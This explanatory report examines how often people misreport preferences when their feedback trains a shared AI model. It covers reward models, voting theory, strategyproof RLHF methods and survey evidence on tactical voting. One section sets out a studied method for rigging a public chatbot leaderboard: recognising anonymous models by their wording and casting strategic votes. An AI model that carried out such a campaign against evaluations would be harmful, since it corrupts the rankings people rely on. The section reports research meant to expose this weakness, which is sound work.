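# How often people misreport their preferences when feedback shapes a shared AI model

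## How feedback becomes a shared model, and what counts as a false report

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model toward outputs that people preferred in comparisons. The developer pools many people's comparisons and trains one model on them, which all users then share. Someone whose tastes differ from the majority's may therefore do better by exaggerating or hiding them than by reporting them accurately. Voters have the same incentive when their favourite candidate cannot win, and economists and political scientists have studied it for decades in elections, school admissions and laboratory voting games. How often people misreport their preferences when the shared result is an AI model is a newer question, with few direct measurements.

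### From one comparison to a trained model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Suppose a student from a poor family asks about applications and is shown two answers. She clicks answer A, which explains the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, over answer B, which covers something else instead.

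The training record of that click contains only the question, the two answers, and the fact that A won. The student's income explains her choice, but the next stage of training doesn't use it because the company combines everyone's clicks anonymously. The record also omits how strongly she prefers A, a weakness of pairwise comparisons that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Her click therefore counts the same as a richer customer's click on B, even though the grant may decide whether she can afford college and the richer customer saves only a few seconds of reading.

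Asking a person to judge every answer that the assistant produces during training would cost too much. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers get round this by fitting a second model to people's comparisons and letting it supply the judgments. This reward model gives each answer a score. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the clicks:

probability that A beats B = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

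Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded clicks as likely as possible. If 1,000 customers compare A with B and 800 of them choose B, the best fit puts B 1.386 points ahead. Had our student clicked B as well, the lead would have been 1.393. Her pivotality, meaning how much her one answer can change the shared result, is less than a hundredth of a point on this pair. (A real reward model is a neural network that also scores answers nobody has compared, so each click has some small effect on those as well.)

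In the last stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting version. Since most of the company's customers are well off, the assistant learns to give less information about the Pell Grant. This hurts the poorer students a lot and helps the majority a little, even though no one lied in their feedback.

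Developers usually repeat this sequence, collecting new comparisons on the improved model and updating the reward model. Some skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, covers this variant alongside the older method. Both methods combine many people's feedback into one model.

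### Where human judgments still enter in 2026

Much training now happens without people comparing answers. In reasoning problems and agent work, a program can often check the result, for instance by running code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says developers often skip preference tuning in these areas. Where no automatic check exists, an AI judge can replace the person. *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward models, traces the spread from human feedback to AI judges and to self-critique, in which a model assesses answers against written principles. AI judges are cheap to run in bulk but may add their own biases.

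People are still part of the process, but the developers' documents don't make clear how large their share is. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also reports that the later training stages aim for behaviour in line with a written constitution, so workers' choices and written principles both feed the same model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the materials for reinforcement learning but does not separate human preferences from AI ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, AI-generated data, and work by experienced professionals, but does not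 mention preference comparisons by name.

What people contribute to training has also changed. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on companies that sell training data, demand has moved from simple labels to tasks, practice environments and automatic verifiers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on people who do this work, describes AI companies paying professionals to write down what makes a good financial analysis or good advertising copy, because no objective test can settle it. Developers can apply one list of these criteria to many answers, so a single false criterion could affect the model more than a single false click, if it survived later review.

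The shift toward automatic checks has a limited effect on misreporting, because nobody has much reason to lie about whether a program runs. Human judgment remains hardest to replace on tone, tact, politics and values, where people want different things from the same model.

### Annotators, stakeholders and ordinary users

A feedback programme is any organised collection of human judgments that a developer uses to train or instruct one shared model. The people who give these judgments do not all want the same thing.

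Annotators judge or compare AI outputs for pay. 凤凰网's report follows one, whom it calls Katya, who had lost her work in content marketing to AI. She joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, where several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Nobody told her whose AI she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client". She was saving to rent a flat when the company cancelled the project without warning. Days later she accepted another, rating chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. An annotator in her position wants the pay and the next assignment. She could hardly have steered the finished model toward her own taste, since she did not know which model it was or whether she would ever use it.

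Stakeholders give input because the model's behaviour affects them. The college-admissions company might invite a group of low-income students, or an association of school counsellors, to comment on how the assistant should handle financial aid. These stakeholders care little about a fee. They want the assistant to mention the grant, so they have a motive to overstate their case if the majority's answers favour leaving it out. An association can also agree on its answers beforehand, which scattered annotators cannot easily do.

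When someone gives a reply in Claude a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic may use the chat in training. OpenAI may also train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to the user's settings. Ordinary users mostly want a better answer to their current question. A thumbs-down is often just a complaint about one reply, and many people who press it probably don't think about the next model.

These are roles more than types of people, since the same person can fill all three in one week. The role still matters a great deal because it determines what someone could gain by answering falsely.

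### Strategic misreports and other false answers

A sincere report states what the person prefers. A strategic misreport is a false answer that someone gives to move the shared result toward what she prefers. Suppose our student would like the assistant to explain the Pell Grant in full, would settle for a one-line mention, and fears that it won't mention the grant at all. She expects the full explanation to lose whatever she does. So when the company asks her to compare the full explanation with the one-line mention, she marks the mention as better, even though she prefers the explanation, because she hopes to help the mention beat no mention at all.

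Most of the other ways to give a false answer have no such purpose:

- **Carelessness.** At the end of a long shift, an annotator clicks the left-hand answer every time without reading either.
- **Confusion.** A rater takes 1 for the top of the scale when it is the bottom, and gives her favourite answer the worst mark.
- **Experimentation.** A new user presses thumbs-down on a good reply to find out what the button does.
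- **Expressive answers.** A user marks down an accurate summary of a politician's career because he detests the politician. He would press the button just as gladly if no developer ever looked at it.
- **Pleasing the researcher.** A participant in a study likes the blunt answer better but picks the polite one, guessing that the experimenter hopes for it.

A change of mind does not count as a false report. A rater who prefers long answers on Monday and short ones on Thursday, after reading fifty long ones in between, was sincere both times, though she looks inconsistent to an analyst who sees only her clicks. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may interpret the same instructions differently, so that one rewards helpfulness and another rewards caution, both in good faith.

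Pay creates a borderline case. An annotator who chooses whatever her reviewer is likely to approve answers falsely for gain, but the gain is her fee, and she may not care what the model learns. Although this harms the quality of the data, it is not a strategic misreport in the sense defined above.

A careless click and a calculated one leave the same record, so researchers need a comparison group of people with nothing to gain from a false answer. Without one, a study will tend to count careless answers as strategic. If 25% of the people who could gain from a particular false answer give it, and 10% of comparable people with nothing to gain give it too, then strategy explains roughly 15 percentage points. The 10% is baseline insincerity, meaning false answers that strategy doesn't explain.

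### Why a strategic person often answers sincerely

It is also a mistake to take a sincere answer as a sign of an honest character. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives an example in which three voters, here named Ann, Ben and Cleo, choose among options a, b and c. Each votes for one option, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. From best to worst, Ann ranks the options a, b, c, Ben ranks them b, a, c, and Cleo ranks them c, b, a.

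If all three vote sincerely, each option gets one vote and a wins the tie. This is Cleo's worst result, and she can improve it by naming b, which then wins with two votes. Ann already has her favourite. Ben has his second choice and cannot improve on it, because naming a changes nothing and naming c makes his least favourite option win. Ann and Ben therefore do best to tell the truth, even if they are willing to lie. Only Cleo has an opportunity, a situation in which some false answer would give her a better result than the sincere one.

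Even Cleo might answer truthfully. To misreport successfully, she has to know or correctly guess how the other two will vote, and work out which false answer helps, which becomes hard with more people and more options. She also has to be willing to misreport and believe that her vote affects the result, which is easy to believe among three voters but much harder when one click moves a score by 0.006. Someone who considers all this and decides that the gain is not worth the effort has answered truthfully for strategic reasons.

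### The overall rate and the conditional rate

Two different numbers can answer the question "how many people misreport?" The conditional rate is the share of people with an opportunity who misreport strategically. The overall rate is the share of all participants who do so. They are connected by a simple product:

overall rate = share with an opportunity × conditional rate

In Grossi's example, one voter in three has an opportunity. If Cleo takes it, the conditional rate is 100% and the overall rate is 33%. If 200 of 1,000 participants have an opportunity and 50 use it, the conditional rate is 25% and the overall rate is 5%.

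Studies commonly report only one of these two rates, and a reader who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of five or more. Election researchers may divide the number of strategic voters by the number of all voters, or only by the number who support candidates with no chance of winning. Laboratory experimenters may give every participant an opportunity to gain by answering falsely, which makes the two rates equal in the laboratory, but they differ elsewhere. Some people wrongly believe they have such an opportunity and gain nothing by answering falsely. Neither rate includes them, so they need to be counted separately.

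### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by a false report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that designing such a rule mostly cannot solve the problem of false reports. Their result covers any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a single winner, provided every option wins under at least some set of rankings. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's first choice wins every time, whatever the others report.

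The proof Grossi presents uses blocking groups. A group is blocking if, for every pair of options, whenever all its members rank one above the other, the lower one cannot win. Under a strategyproof rule of the kind just described, everybody together forms a blocking group, the people shared by any two blocking groups also form one, and whenever everybody is divided into two groups, exactly one of them is blocking. If the number of people is finite, it follows that one person forms a blocking group alone, and that person is the dictator.

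So under every non-dictatorial rule of this kind, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward models in RLHF rank answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would, even though RLHF is not an election. People can sometimes gain by misreporting under the Borda count too.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, where no one can gain by voting insincerely under simple majority rule. It also assumes that people may rank the options in any order. In Grossi's counterexample, three friends choose between a short, medium or long hike, and none of them ranks the medium one last. When preferences line up along a scale like that, some rules give no one a reason to misstate them. Preferences about the length of a chatbot's answers might fit such a scale, but preferences about how it treats religion or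 abortion probably do not.

The theorem concerns whether opportunities for false reports exist, not how many people take them. A rule counts as manipulable if one voter could gain from a false report in one possible situation, however rare the situation and however small the gain. A rule that invites a false report once in a million votes is therefore classified the same way as one that invites a false report in every second vote. The definition also assumes that this voter knows everyone else's ballot, which Grossi calls unrealistic in general, though reasonable for a small committee or an election with good polls. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) similarly criticize classical results in this field for typically covering the worst case and ignoring how real preferences are distributed.

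## When a false report pays under common training methods

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards false reports, but it doesn't show when this happens in AI training. Under standard RLHF, an annotator can sometimes get her favourite answer by ranking a good rival below a bad answer. Whether this helps her in the finished model depends mainly on how strongly training favours the top-scoring answer and how many other people gave feedback.

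### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count ranks options by how often each one beats the others across all voters' rankings. Fitting scores to clicks with the Bradley–Terry formula looks like a different exercise. For the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues that both put the answers in the same order, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, give a short proof. It is easiest to follow when the developer compares every pair of answers equally often:

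1. Pick one answer and raise its score slightly. The recorded clicks become more likely if the answer won more comparisons than the formula predicts, and less likely if it won fewer.
2. At the best fit, no small change to any score helps. Each answer's predicted number of wins must therefore equal its actual number of wins.
3. All the answers face the same opponents, so a higher score always means more predicted wins. The answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score, the runner-up the second highest, and so on.

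(Strictly, an answer doesn't face itself. The proof treats each answer as drawing with itself, which adds the same half-win to all of them.)

The Borda count adds up actual wins, so the orders agree. These steps don't require annotators to click in the way the formula assumes, which matters because people who disagree with each other generally don't click that way. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry.

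Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count is the average, across annotators, of the share of answers each annotator likes less than that one. An annotator can therefore widen the gap between two answers' counts by claiming to rank other answers between them.

### A false ranking that changes the winner

Suppose three annotators, Dora, Emil and Faye, each judge all six pairs of four answers. From best to worst, Dora ranks the answers a, b, c, d, Emil ranks them b, a, c, d, and Faye ranks them c, b, a, d. If everyone is sincere, b wins the most comparisons, and Dora gets her second choice.

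Dora then reports the ranking a, d, c, b instead:

| Answer | Wins if all are sincere | Wins after Dora's false report |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 6 |
| b | 7 | 5 |
| c | 5 | 5 |
| d | 0 | 2 |

Dora's favourite, a, now comes first, although it has won no extra comparisons. She changed only the three comparisons that don't involve a, and two of those changes took wins away from b.

The fitted scores behave as the proof requires. After the false report, a scores about 0.37 points above b and c, and d scores about 1.14 below them. The formula then predicts that a beats b 59% of the time, c 59% and d 82%. These average to 67%, or six wins in nine. (With sincere reports d loses everything, and the best fit would push its score down without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on extreme scores, which keeps them finite and leaves the order as it was.)

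Dora could submit 24 different rankings, and only this one makes answer a the sole winner. The milder ranking a, c, b, d produces a three-way tie. If she puts b last but leaves c second, a ties with c. She has to rank the answer that everyone dislikes above two decent ones, and she can work that out only if she knows roughly how Emil and Faye will answer. Experimenters have tested whether real people find such a ballot, using a laboratory committee with these same rankings.

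Whether an annotator can gain from a false report also depends on which candidate answers the developer includes. If d had not been among the candidates, Dora could have achieved at best a three-way tie. A developer who draws candidates from an already good model will seldom include an answer that everybody ranks last, so annotators will have fewer bad answers to rank above a rival to their favorite.

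Another such choice is how to treat disagreement before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers reduce each pair to its majority verdict and discard the split. Training then resembles the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Here b beats all three others when everyone is sincere. Dora's false report reverses only the contest between b and c, which leaves a, b and c tied on two wins each, and no other report would do better for her. An and Du propose replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that, like Copeland, always choose the answer that beats every other one head to head when one exists, because they consider such rules less manipulable. These rules are still not strategyproof, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers them too once they have a way to break ties.

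In the proof, each answer's score can vary independently, but a real reward model is a neural network that computes all the scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that a model restricted in this way can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. A false report may therefore not have the effect that the annotator calculated.

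### The same weakness on a public leaderboard

Chatbot leaderboards allow a test with real data, because many of them fit the same Bradley–Terry formula to people's votes between two anonymous models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect of adding strategic votes to about 100,000 public votes on 55 models from the leaderboard LMArena.

Their simplest strategy is close to Dora's. If the favourite is one of the two models shown, the manipulator votes for it. Otherwise he votes for whichever of the two he thinks is worse. With at most 10,000 added votes, this moved some models up by as many as 15 places. A slower strategy, which recalculates the whole ranking each time to find the most useful vote, moved some up by 20. Fewer than 2,000 votes were often enough to gain two or three places.

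The manipulator needs to know which models he is looking at, even though the leaderboard hides their names. Fleisig and colleagues recognised openly downloadable models from their wording more than 80% of the time. They recognised models available only through a company's servers closer to 40 or 50% of the time, which was still enough for the strategy to work. They also describe a strategy in which a voter votes sincerely but asks questions only in a language that her favourite model handles well.

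These results confirm that false answers about unrelated options can change real Bradley–Terry scores. They are weaker evidence about annotators, because 2,000 votes is a campaign rather than one person's feedback. The motives also differ, since a company that wants to raise its model's score doesn't care if a poor model's score rises too, but an annotator who will use the finished assistant is affected by whatever else her false answers teach it.

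### How hard training pushes toward the top answer

In the example, Dora's false report gave d two wins that it didn't deserve. That costs her nothing if the assistant always gives the top-scoring answer. In practice, the usual penalty for straying from the starting version lets lower-scoring answers survive with some probability. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of such training:

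new share of an answer ∝ starting share × exp(pressure × score)

Here "pressure" stands for how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the starting version. Suppose the assistant starts out giving each of the four answers equally often, and suppose a is worth 3 points to Dora, b 2, c 1 and d nothing. The formula then gives these results:

| | Low pressure (1), sincere | Low pressure (1), false | High pressure (5), sincere | High pressure (5), false |
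|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a | 31% | 38% | 9% | 76% |
| Share of b | 50% | 27% | 90% | 12% |
| Share of c | 19% | 27% | 1% | 12% |
| Share of d | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Average value to Dora | 2.12 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.64 |

Under high pressure, the false report works almost as well as it would in an election. Under low pressure it backfires, because Dora sees her favourite only a little more often, while she sees b much less often and now gets d about one time in eleven or twelve. She breaks even at a pressure of about 1.7. An annotator who doesn't know whose model she is training, like Katya at Mercor, has no way to know whether the pressure is above or below that level.

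### What a strategyproof method costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked what it would take to remove every opportunity to gain from a false report. They assume that how much an annotator likes an answer depends on its features, such as detail or warmth, and on the weight she gives each one. Her clicks follow those weights, with some noise. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get a finished model she likes better by clicking as though she had different weights, whatever the other annotators report. The definition concerns the whole pattern of her clicks because a single odd click might be noise.

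Some training methods are designed for people who disagree and, unlike ordinary RLHF, record who made each choice. One of them estimates how much each annotator values each quality, then trains the model with the highest total score across all annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues show with two annotators that this method rewards exaggeration. Suppose Gus cares only about detail and Hana only about warmth. A balanced answer has 0.5 units of each, and a dry answer has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both are sincere, the balanced answer wins by 1 point to 0.75, and Gus gets 0.5 points. If Gus instead clicks as though he disliked warmth as much as he likes detail, the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to him. Its total falls to 0.5, the dry answer wins, and Gus gets 0.75. The same tactic works against a method that maximises the satisfaction of whoever is worst off.

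A single annotator can do much more damage by claiming to care about a feature that nobody cares about. Here is a version of their proof with numbers. Ten annotators want accuracy and give it a weight of 1. Gus wants only to see his employer's name, also with a weight of 1, and the method accepts weights of up to 10. One candidate answer has 0.98 units of accuracy. The other has no accuracy, 0.1 units of employer mentions, and 0.99 units of rhyme, which none of them wants. If Gus exaggerated his real wish to a weight of 10, the second answer would get only 1 point, against 9.8 for the first. If he instead gives rhyme a weight of 10, the second answer gets 9.9 points and wins. The group ends up with an answer worth 0.1 points to Gus and nothing to anyone else.

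Removing every incentive to misreport can greatly reduce welfare, meaning the total value of the model to all annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. For methods that don't use chance, they translate the training problem into an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method with at least three possible answers must let one annotator, the dictator, decide the result. Suppose that, among 100 annotators, the dictator values one answer at 1 and another at almost 1, while the other 99 value the first at almost nothing and the second at 1. The dictator's choice then produces a total of about 1 when about 100 was achievable. The same bound applies to methods that use chance, since a later theorem of Gibbard's shows that a strategyproof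 method of this kind can only mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed answers.

This bound is a worst case. If the annotators mostly agree, a dictator picked from among them will choose well for everyone. The bound assumes that people may have any preferences at all. The ways around it start by dropping that assumption or by making people worse off when they report falsely.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, had already found a similar impossibility for a robot that learns by watching several people operate it. They also studied what happens when each person receives the outcome she demonstrates, so that pretending to like a bad option means putting up with it for a while. In a vote among three people over three options, they calculate that in one ninth of the possible preference profiles someone could gain by announcing a false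 choice but not by demonstrating one. If the demonstrations last long enough, nobody gains by keeping up the pretence. Ordinary annotation lacks this safeguard because Dora can mark d above b without having to use d. Payments could replace it, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions schemes that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, consider payments often impractical and look for a method that doesn't need them.

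### Taking the median instead of the average

Pessimistic Median of MLEs estimates each annotator's weights from her own clicks, along with a margin of error. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains the clicks. The method then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Ten of the eleven annotators give rhyme a weight of zero, so the median is zero and Gus's passion for rhyme has no effect, however strongly he claims to love it.

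To see why exaggeration fails more generally, suppose first that the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly. The chosen model will have as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. An annotator who likes warmth has nothing to gain if the median is already positive. If it is negative, her own weight is already above it, and raising her weight further leaves the median where it was. Telling the truth is then always at least as good as any false report. (Whether people behave more truthfully when a median replaces an average is a separate question, which experimenters have studied.)

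The argument assumes that the features are independent, meaning that training can raise or lower each one without affecting the others. This assumption lets the method avoid the 1/k bound. It fails for Gus and Hana, because they could get more detail only by accepting less warmth. If it held, a model could offer the maximum of both, and they would have no conflict. In chatbot answers, tone and factual accuracy may be close to independent, but an answer clearly can't be both very thorough and very short.

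In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy clicks, and an error can give a median near zero the wrong sign. This leaves a small incentive to misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the possible gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover the full range of models that training could produce, because a false report might steer the result anywhere in that range.

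The upper bound on the method's shortfall from the best achievable welfare has two parts. If k annotators each make n comparisons, the first part is proportional to 1/√k and the second to k/√n. A developer who doubles the number of annotators therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part from growing.

The proof of the welfare guarantee also relies on the median weight approaching the average as the pool grows, which happens if preferences are spread evenly around their average but not if they are lopsided. Suppose one student in five gives information about the Pell Grant a weight of 10, and the others give it −1 because it takes up space. The average weight is 1.2, so including the information is best overall. But the median is −1 however many students take part, so a developer who follows it will leave the information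 out. Using the median limits the influence of a person who pretends to care a great deal, but also that of a minority who really do.

### When the model chooses between two answers

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring result for ordinary RLHF in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. In their setting, the finished model always chooses between two given answers, gets the same mix of choices in use as in training, and picks each answer with the probability that the fitted scores predict. They prove that, on average, such a model does each person exactly as much good or harm as drawing one annotator at random for each choice and following her click.

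The proof relies on the same property as the Borda result, that predicted wins match actual wins at the best fit. It leads to a different conclusion about false reports because nobody now picks an overall winner. Suppose that annotators' labels are deterministic, meaning that each person always clicks the answer she prefers. Dora's click matters only if the draw falls on her, and then a false click gives her the worse of the two answers. She can't gain by lying, so the rule is strategyproof.

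Dora's false ranking made her favourite the top answer out of four, but it hurts her when the finished model chooses between pairs of answers. Suppose the model is given the same six pairs that the three annotators judged, each equally often. With sincere reports, a wins 6 of the 18 clicks, b 7 and c 5, and the average value to Dora is 2.06. After her false report, the average falls to 1.83 because the lie only replaces some good answers with bad ones.

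The clicks do have to be deterministic. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if people click with the noise that the Bradley–Terry formula describes, they always gain a little by exaggerating, and would gain more by exaggerating further, however much they already exaggerate. A person with a slight preference for short answers, who would normally choose them 60% of the time, does better by choosing them every time. This is a weaker kind of manipulation than Dora's because each extra click still goes to the answer the person prefers overall. It isn't a strategic misreport in the usual sense, and it arguably makes the data cleaner. The incentive also fades quickly as people become more decisive, since the distance from the strategyproof rule is at most proportional to a quantity that shrinks exponentially as each annotator's margin on her closest call grows.

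Kleine Buening and colleagues' negative result is compatible with this positive one. In the case of Gus and Hana, the method estimated how strongly each person felt and added up the strengths, so a person could gain by exaggerating. With deterministic clicks in a pooled dataset, only the direction of each preference counts. Dora could gain by misreporting because there were four answers and training pushed toward a single winner. With only two answers at a time and no such push, she has no rival answer to rank falsely below a bad one.

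A chatbot that writes its own answers is closer to Dora's original problem, because it has countless possible answers to each question and developers train it to favour the ones that score highest. The reassuring result fits better where the model has only two options, such as helping with a borderline request or refusing it, and where the company collects feedback on the same kinds of request that users later make. If the mix of requests changes between training and use, the guarantee no longer holds.

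Drawing annotators at random protects against false reports, but it too loses welfare, because it gives each annotator her own way some of the time and finds few compromises. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case it yields an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable welfare. This again happens when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They also calculated the loss for real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. The loss in these data was limited, and it was smaller where larger majorities agreed. The worst case may therefore be uncommon, though the pattern in the Pell Grant example shows how it could arise.

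### How one person's pull shrinks as the pool grows

Dora was one of three annotators, and few feedback programmes are that small. With 300 annotators, 100 for each of the three rankings, sincere reports would give b 700 wins, a 600 and c 500. Each false report of Dora's kind takes two wins from b and leaves the totals for a and c unchanged, so 51 of the 100 people who share her ranking would have to submit one for a to win. If only the winner matters, one person alone cannot change the result. If training lets the scores shift the shares of all the answers, she still has a very small effect.

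These 300 people had a fixed lead to overcome, but in other pools the contest might be close enough for one report to decide it. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) summarises earlier work showing that, for many common voting rules, the chance of this shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, if voters form their preferences independently and in the same way. Multiplying the number of voters by 100 therefore cuts the upper limit on that chance to a tenth. The same limit applies to any small group of fixed size, but a group that grows with the pool can keep its influence.

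The calculation is simpler in Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, because a person's influence on the result equals her share of the labels. For example, someone who supplies one label in a thousand determines a thousandth of the result.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that one annotator can ruin the outcome in a pool of any size, but their proof relies on making everybody else's preferences weaker as the pool grows. Gus could outweigh ten people because the method accepted weights ten times as large as theirs. Against a thousand people with the same preferences, he would need to claim a weight of about a thousand. A developer can largely prevent this by limiting how much any one person's feedback counts.

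An annotator in a large programme can still have a lot of influence on some questions. Annotators don't all judge the same comparisons, and only a handful may have given any feedback on an unusual subject. The weights in Wojtowicz and colleagues' result can differ from one choice to the next, so a person's influence on a choice depends on their share of the labels for it. An annotator who supplies three of the ten labels on questions about a small religious community has 30% of the weight on those questions, even if she is one of 5,000 people in the programme. A reward model also generalises from other subjects, which would dilute her influence by an amount that neither she nor the developer could easily calculate.

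## How often voters misreport in real elections

One voter in a national election usually has less influence than one annotator in a large feedback programme, yet some voters choose a candidate they like less than their favourite. Estimates of how many do this range from under 2% to 35%, and one study classes up to 85% of voters as strategic. These figures conflict less than they appear to because they are percentages of different groups. In Germany, where the evidence is best, about 35% of voters whose favourite is out of contention vote for someone else. Most voters have a favourite who can win, so the share of the whole electorate that misreports is much smaller.

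### Why a ballot doesn't show whether it is sincere

In Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, some voters liked Yitzhak Mordechai best and Benjamin Netanyahu least, but doubted that Mordechai could win. The book *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting* describes how some of them considered voting for Ehud Barak, who could win. If they did vote for him, their ballots would have looked the same as those of his keenest supporters.

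Counting more ballots doesn't show how many voters misreported their preferences. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) cites a proof by the economists Arianna Degan and Antonio Merlo that the votes in any single election are consistent with everyone having voted sincerely under some set of preferences. Researchers therefore have to ask people about their preferences, estimate them from the votes of similar people elsewhere, or look for elections whose unusual rules reveal where votes and preferences differ.

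### Asking people which party they prefer

Blais and Gschwend, in *Strategic Defection Across Elections, Parties, and Voters*, used surveys of 24,080 voters in 25 elections, nearly all between 2001 and 2006. Respondents rated the main parties from 0 to 10, and the top-rated party counted as their favourite, with ties going to the party they felt closest to. By this measure, 26% of respondents voted for a party other than their favourite. Some of them voted for the party whose leader they liked best, which is a sincere reason. Excluding them left 22%.

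The results varied widely by country:

| Election | Apparent strategic desertion |
|---|---|
| Spain, 2004 | 6% |
| United Kingdom, 2005 | 8% |
| United States, 2004 | 14% |
| Canada, 2004 | 16% |
| Germany, 2002 (district vote) | 24% |
| Taiwan, 2001 | 37% |
| Brazil | 68% |

Blais and Gschwend don't believe their own figure for Brazil. Brazilians often vote for a local candidate who can bring money to the area, whatever the candidate's party, and the surveys couldn't separate those votes from strategic ones.

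The same problem probably inflates the other figures. People whose favourite party was strong in their own constituency had little reason to desert it, but 11% of them apparently did, compared with 34% of people whose favourite party was weak there. If the 11% is all baseline insincerity and survey error, and both affect everyone equally, strategy explains about 23 of those 34 percentage points and only about half of the 22% overall. This rough correction may be too large, since supporters of a strong party sometimes have a strategic reason to desert it. Some Germans, for example, vote for their party's small coalition partner because it might otherwise miss the minimum share needed to enter parliament.

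Desertion was about as common under proportional representation (22%) as under other systems (21%). This is also suspicious, because a vote for a small party is much less likely to be wasted when parties win seats in proportion to their votes. Voters in proportional systems can have other strategic reasons to desert a party, such as influencing the next coalition, but survey error common to both kinds of system would produce the same pattern.

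The estimate also depends heavily on how researchers identify a voter's favourite. When Blais and Gschwend instead used the party that respondents placed closest to themselves on a left–right scale, the share who deserted their favourite rose from 26% to 37%. Earlier surveys mostly found that 3% to 17% of voters chose someone other than their favourite. Spenkuch cites work by the political scientists Michael Alvarez and Jonathan Nagler showing that survey design alone can change the estimate by a factor of seven.

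### Tactical voting in Britain since 2024

Polls about the United Kingdom's 2024 general election asked people directly about tactical voting. In the Electoral Reform Society's *A System Out of Step*, one voter in three reported casting a tactical vote instead of voting for their preferred party. UK Election Analysis' *Tactical voting* cites polling before the election in which 19% intended to vote mainly to keep another party out. Best for Britain's *2024 General Election Impact Report* puts tactical voters at 17%, or about five million people. The Electoral Reform Society campaigns to replace the voting system and Best for Britain ran a tactical voting website, so both have an interest in the subject.

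The definitions differ too, because someone can vote to keep a party out without misreporting her preference. A Labour supporter who votes Labour mostly to get rid of a Conservative MP could truthfully give a pollster that reason, even though she has voted for her favourite.

The results leave little doubt that many people really did vote tactically. The Liberal Democrats won a record 72 seats with 12.2% of the vote, although their share had hardly risen since the previous election. The British Election Study's *The Liberal Democrats in 2024* names tactical voting by Labour supporters as one of the main reasons. According to *The most disproportionate UK election*, a study of the constituency results, tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats increased where voters thought the local race was competitive. We would expect that pattern if people were voting strategically, but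 random survey error wouldn't produce it.

The Political Quarterly reports that tactical voting in 2024 was widespread among Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green supporters but much weaker on the right. This may be changing, as YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in February 2026* (2026) points to recent by-elections in which voters on both sides seem to have voted tactically.

### Estimating preferences from similar towns

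A structural model lets researchers estimate misreporting without surveying voters. It describes mathematically how voters form preferences and turn them into votes, and researchers look for the version that best fits the published election results. *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2013) applied this method to a Japanese general election in which each district elected one member of parliament.

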